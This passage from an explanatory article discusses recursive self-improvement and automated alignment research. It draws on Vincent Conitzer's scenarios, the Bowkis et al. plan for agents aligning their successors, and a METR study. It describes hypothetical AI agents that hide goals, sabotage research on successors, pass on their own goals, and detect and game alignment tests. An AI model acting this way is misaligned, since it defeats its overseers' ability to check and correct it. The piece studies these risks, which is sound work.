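- **A stronger version of today's AI.** It hacks systems and proves theorems more easily, but mostly stays within computers.
- **An AI that acts directly in the physical world.** It might run factories of robots or send out space probes, but people could still follow its reasoning.
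- **An AI that people can't understand.** It would be hard for such an AI even to ask what people want. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better cybersecurity might be a sensible precaution for the first outcome but would do little about the last. Conitzer doesn't know whether anyone has worked out which outcome is most likely. Anthropic's essay seems closest to the first, since Anthropic expects drug trials, elections and other slow processes to limit how quickly most people's lives change.

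Companies may also be exaggerating. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the management professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". In a small test as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could. The AI did so from a single prompt, then found ways to improve the result when asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so this was not self-improvement, but the test shows how much of the execution a user can already delegate.

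### Whose goals a successor gets

If AI systems build their successors, they may also have to make sure that those successors have the right goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan of this kind:

1. People build a first research agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
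2. Agent 0 helps them to align Agent 1 and to estimate the chance that Agent 1 has a hidden goal.
3. If the chance is low enough, they deploy Agent 1, which helps with Agent 2.
4. At each round, the agents do more of the research and people do less.

If the plan works, each successor gets the goals that people intended. An agent whose hidden goal goes undetected could sabotage the research on its successor and perhaps give that successor its own goal. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about unintentional errors, which could leave a successor with a goal that neither people nor the earlier agent wanted.

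This could happen because alignment is harder to check than capability. A developer can measure whether a model writes faster code, but can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results mean. People often get these judgments wrong, so an agent that learns from their approval may learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

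Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test", which would tip off the model taking the test. People focused on the experiment's design might miss this.

Correct results can add up to the wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Agent 1 has a hidden goal, and Agent 0 writes ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 4,096, a chance of about 0.02%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and the papers are worthless, the real chance is about 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. That is roughly 80 times as high, although no paper contains a false result. Agents that share the same weights and training are especially likely to share such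 assumptions.

In most sciences, later work exposes this kind of error, but the company might discover it only after deploying a misaligned successor, which would by then be helping to assess its own successor.

Success on well-defined safety problems is only partly reassuring. Anthropic's agents did very well at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The automated researchers that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour had similar help from people. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies most strongly once agents start to decide what to measure, because a flaw in an agent's measure would affect all later work that relied on it.

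They see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge well. Developers could train them on similar problems with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but they would need some way to check that it has. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate and asking a person to decide a single disputed point. That approach still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

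Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment is close to a contradiction, because building the AI that does the work would be the last alignment work people did themselves. If they got it wrong, they could not correct it later. This objection is strong against handing over the whole job at once, but weaker against a gradual handover in which people can still test each successor.

But those tests may be getting less reliable. In a study METR published in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A successor that can detect when its developers are checking its goals could pass whatever those goals are.
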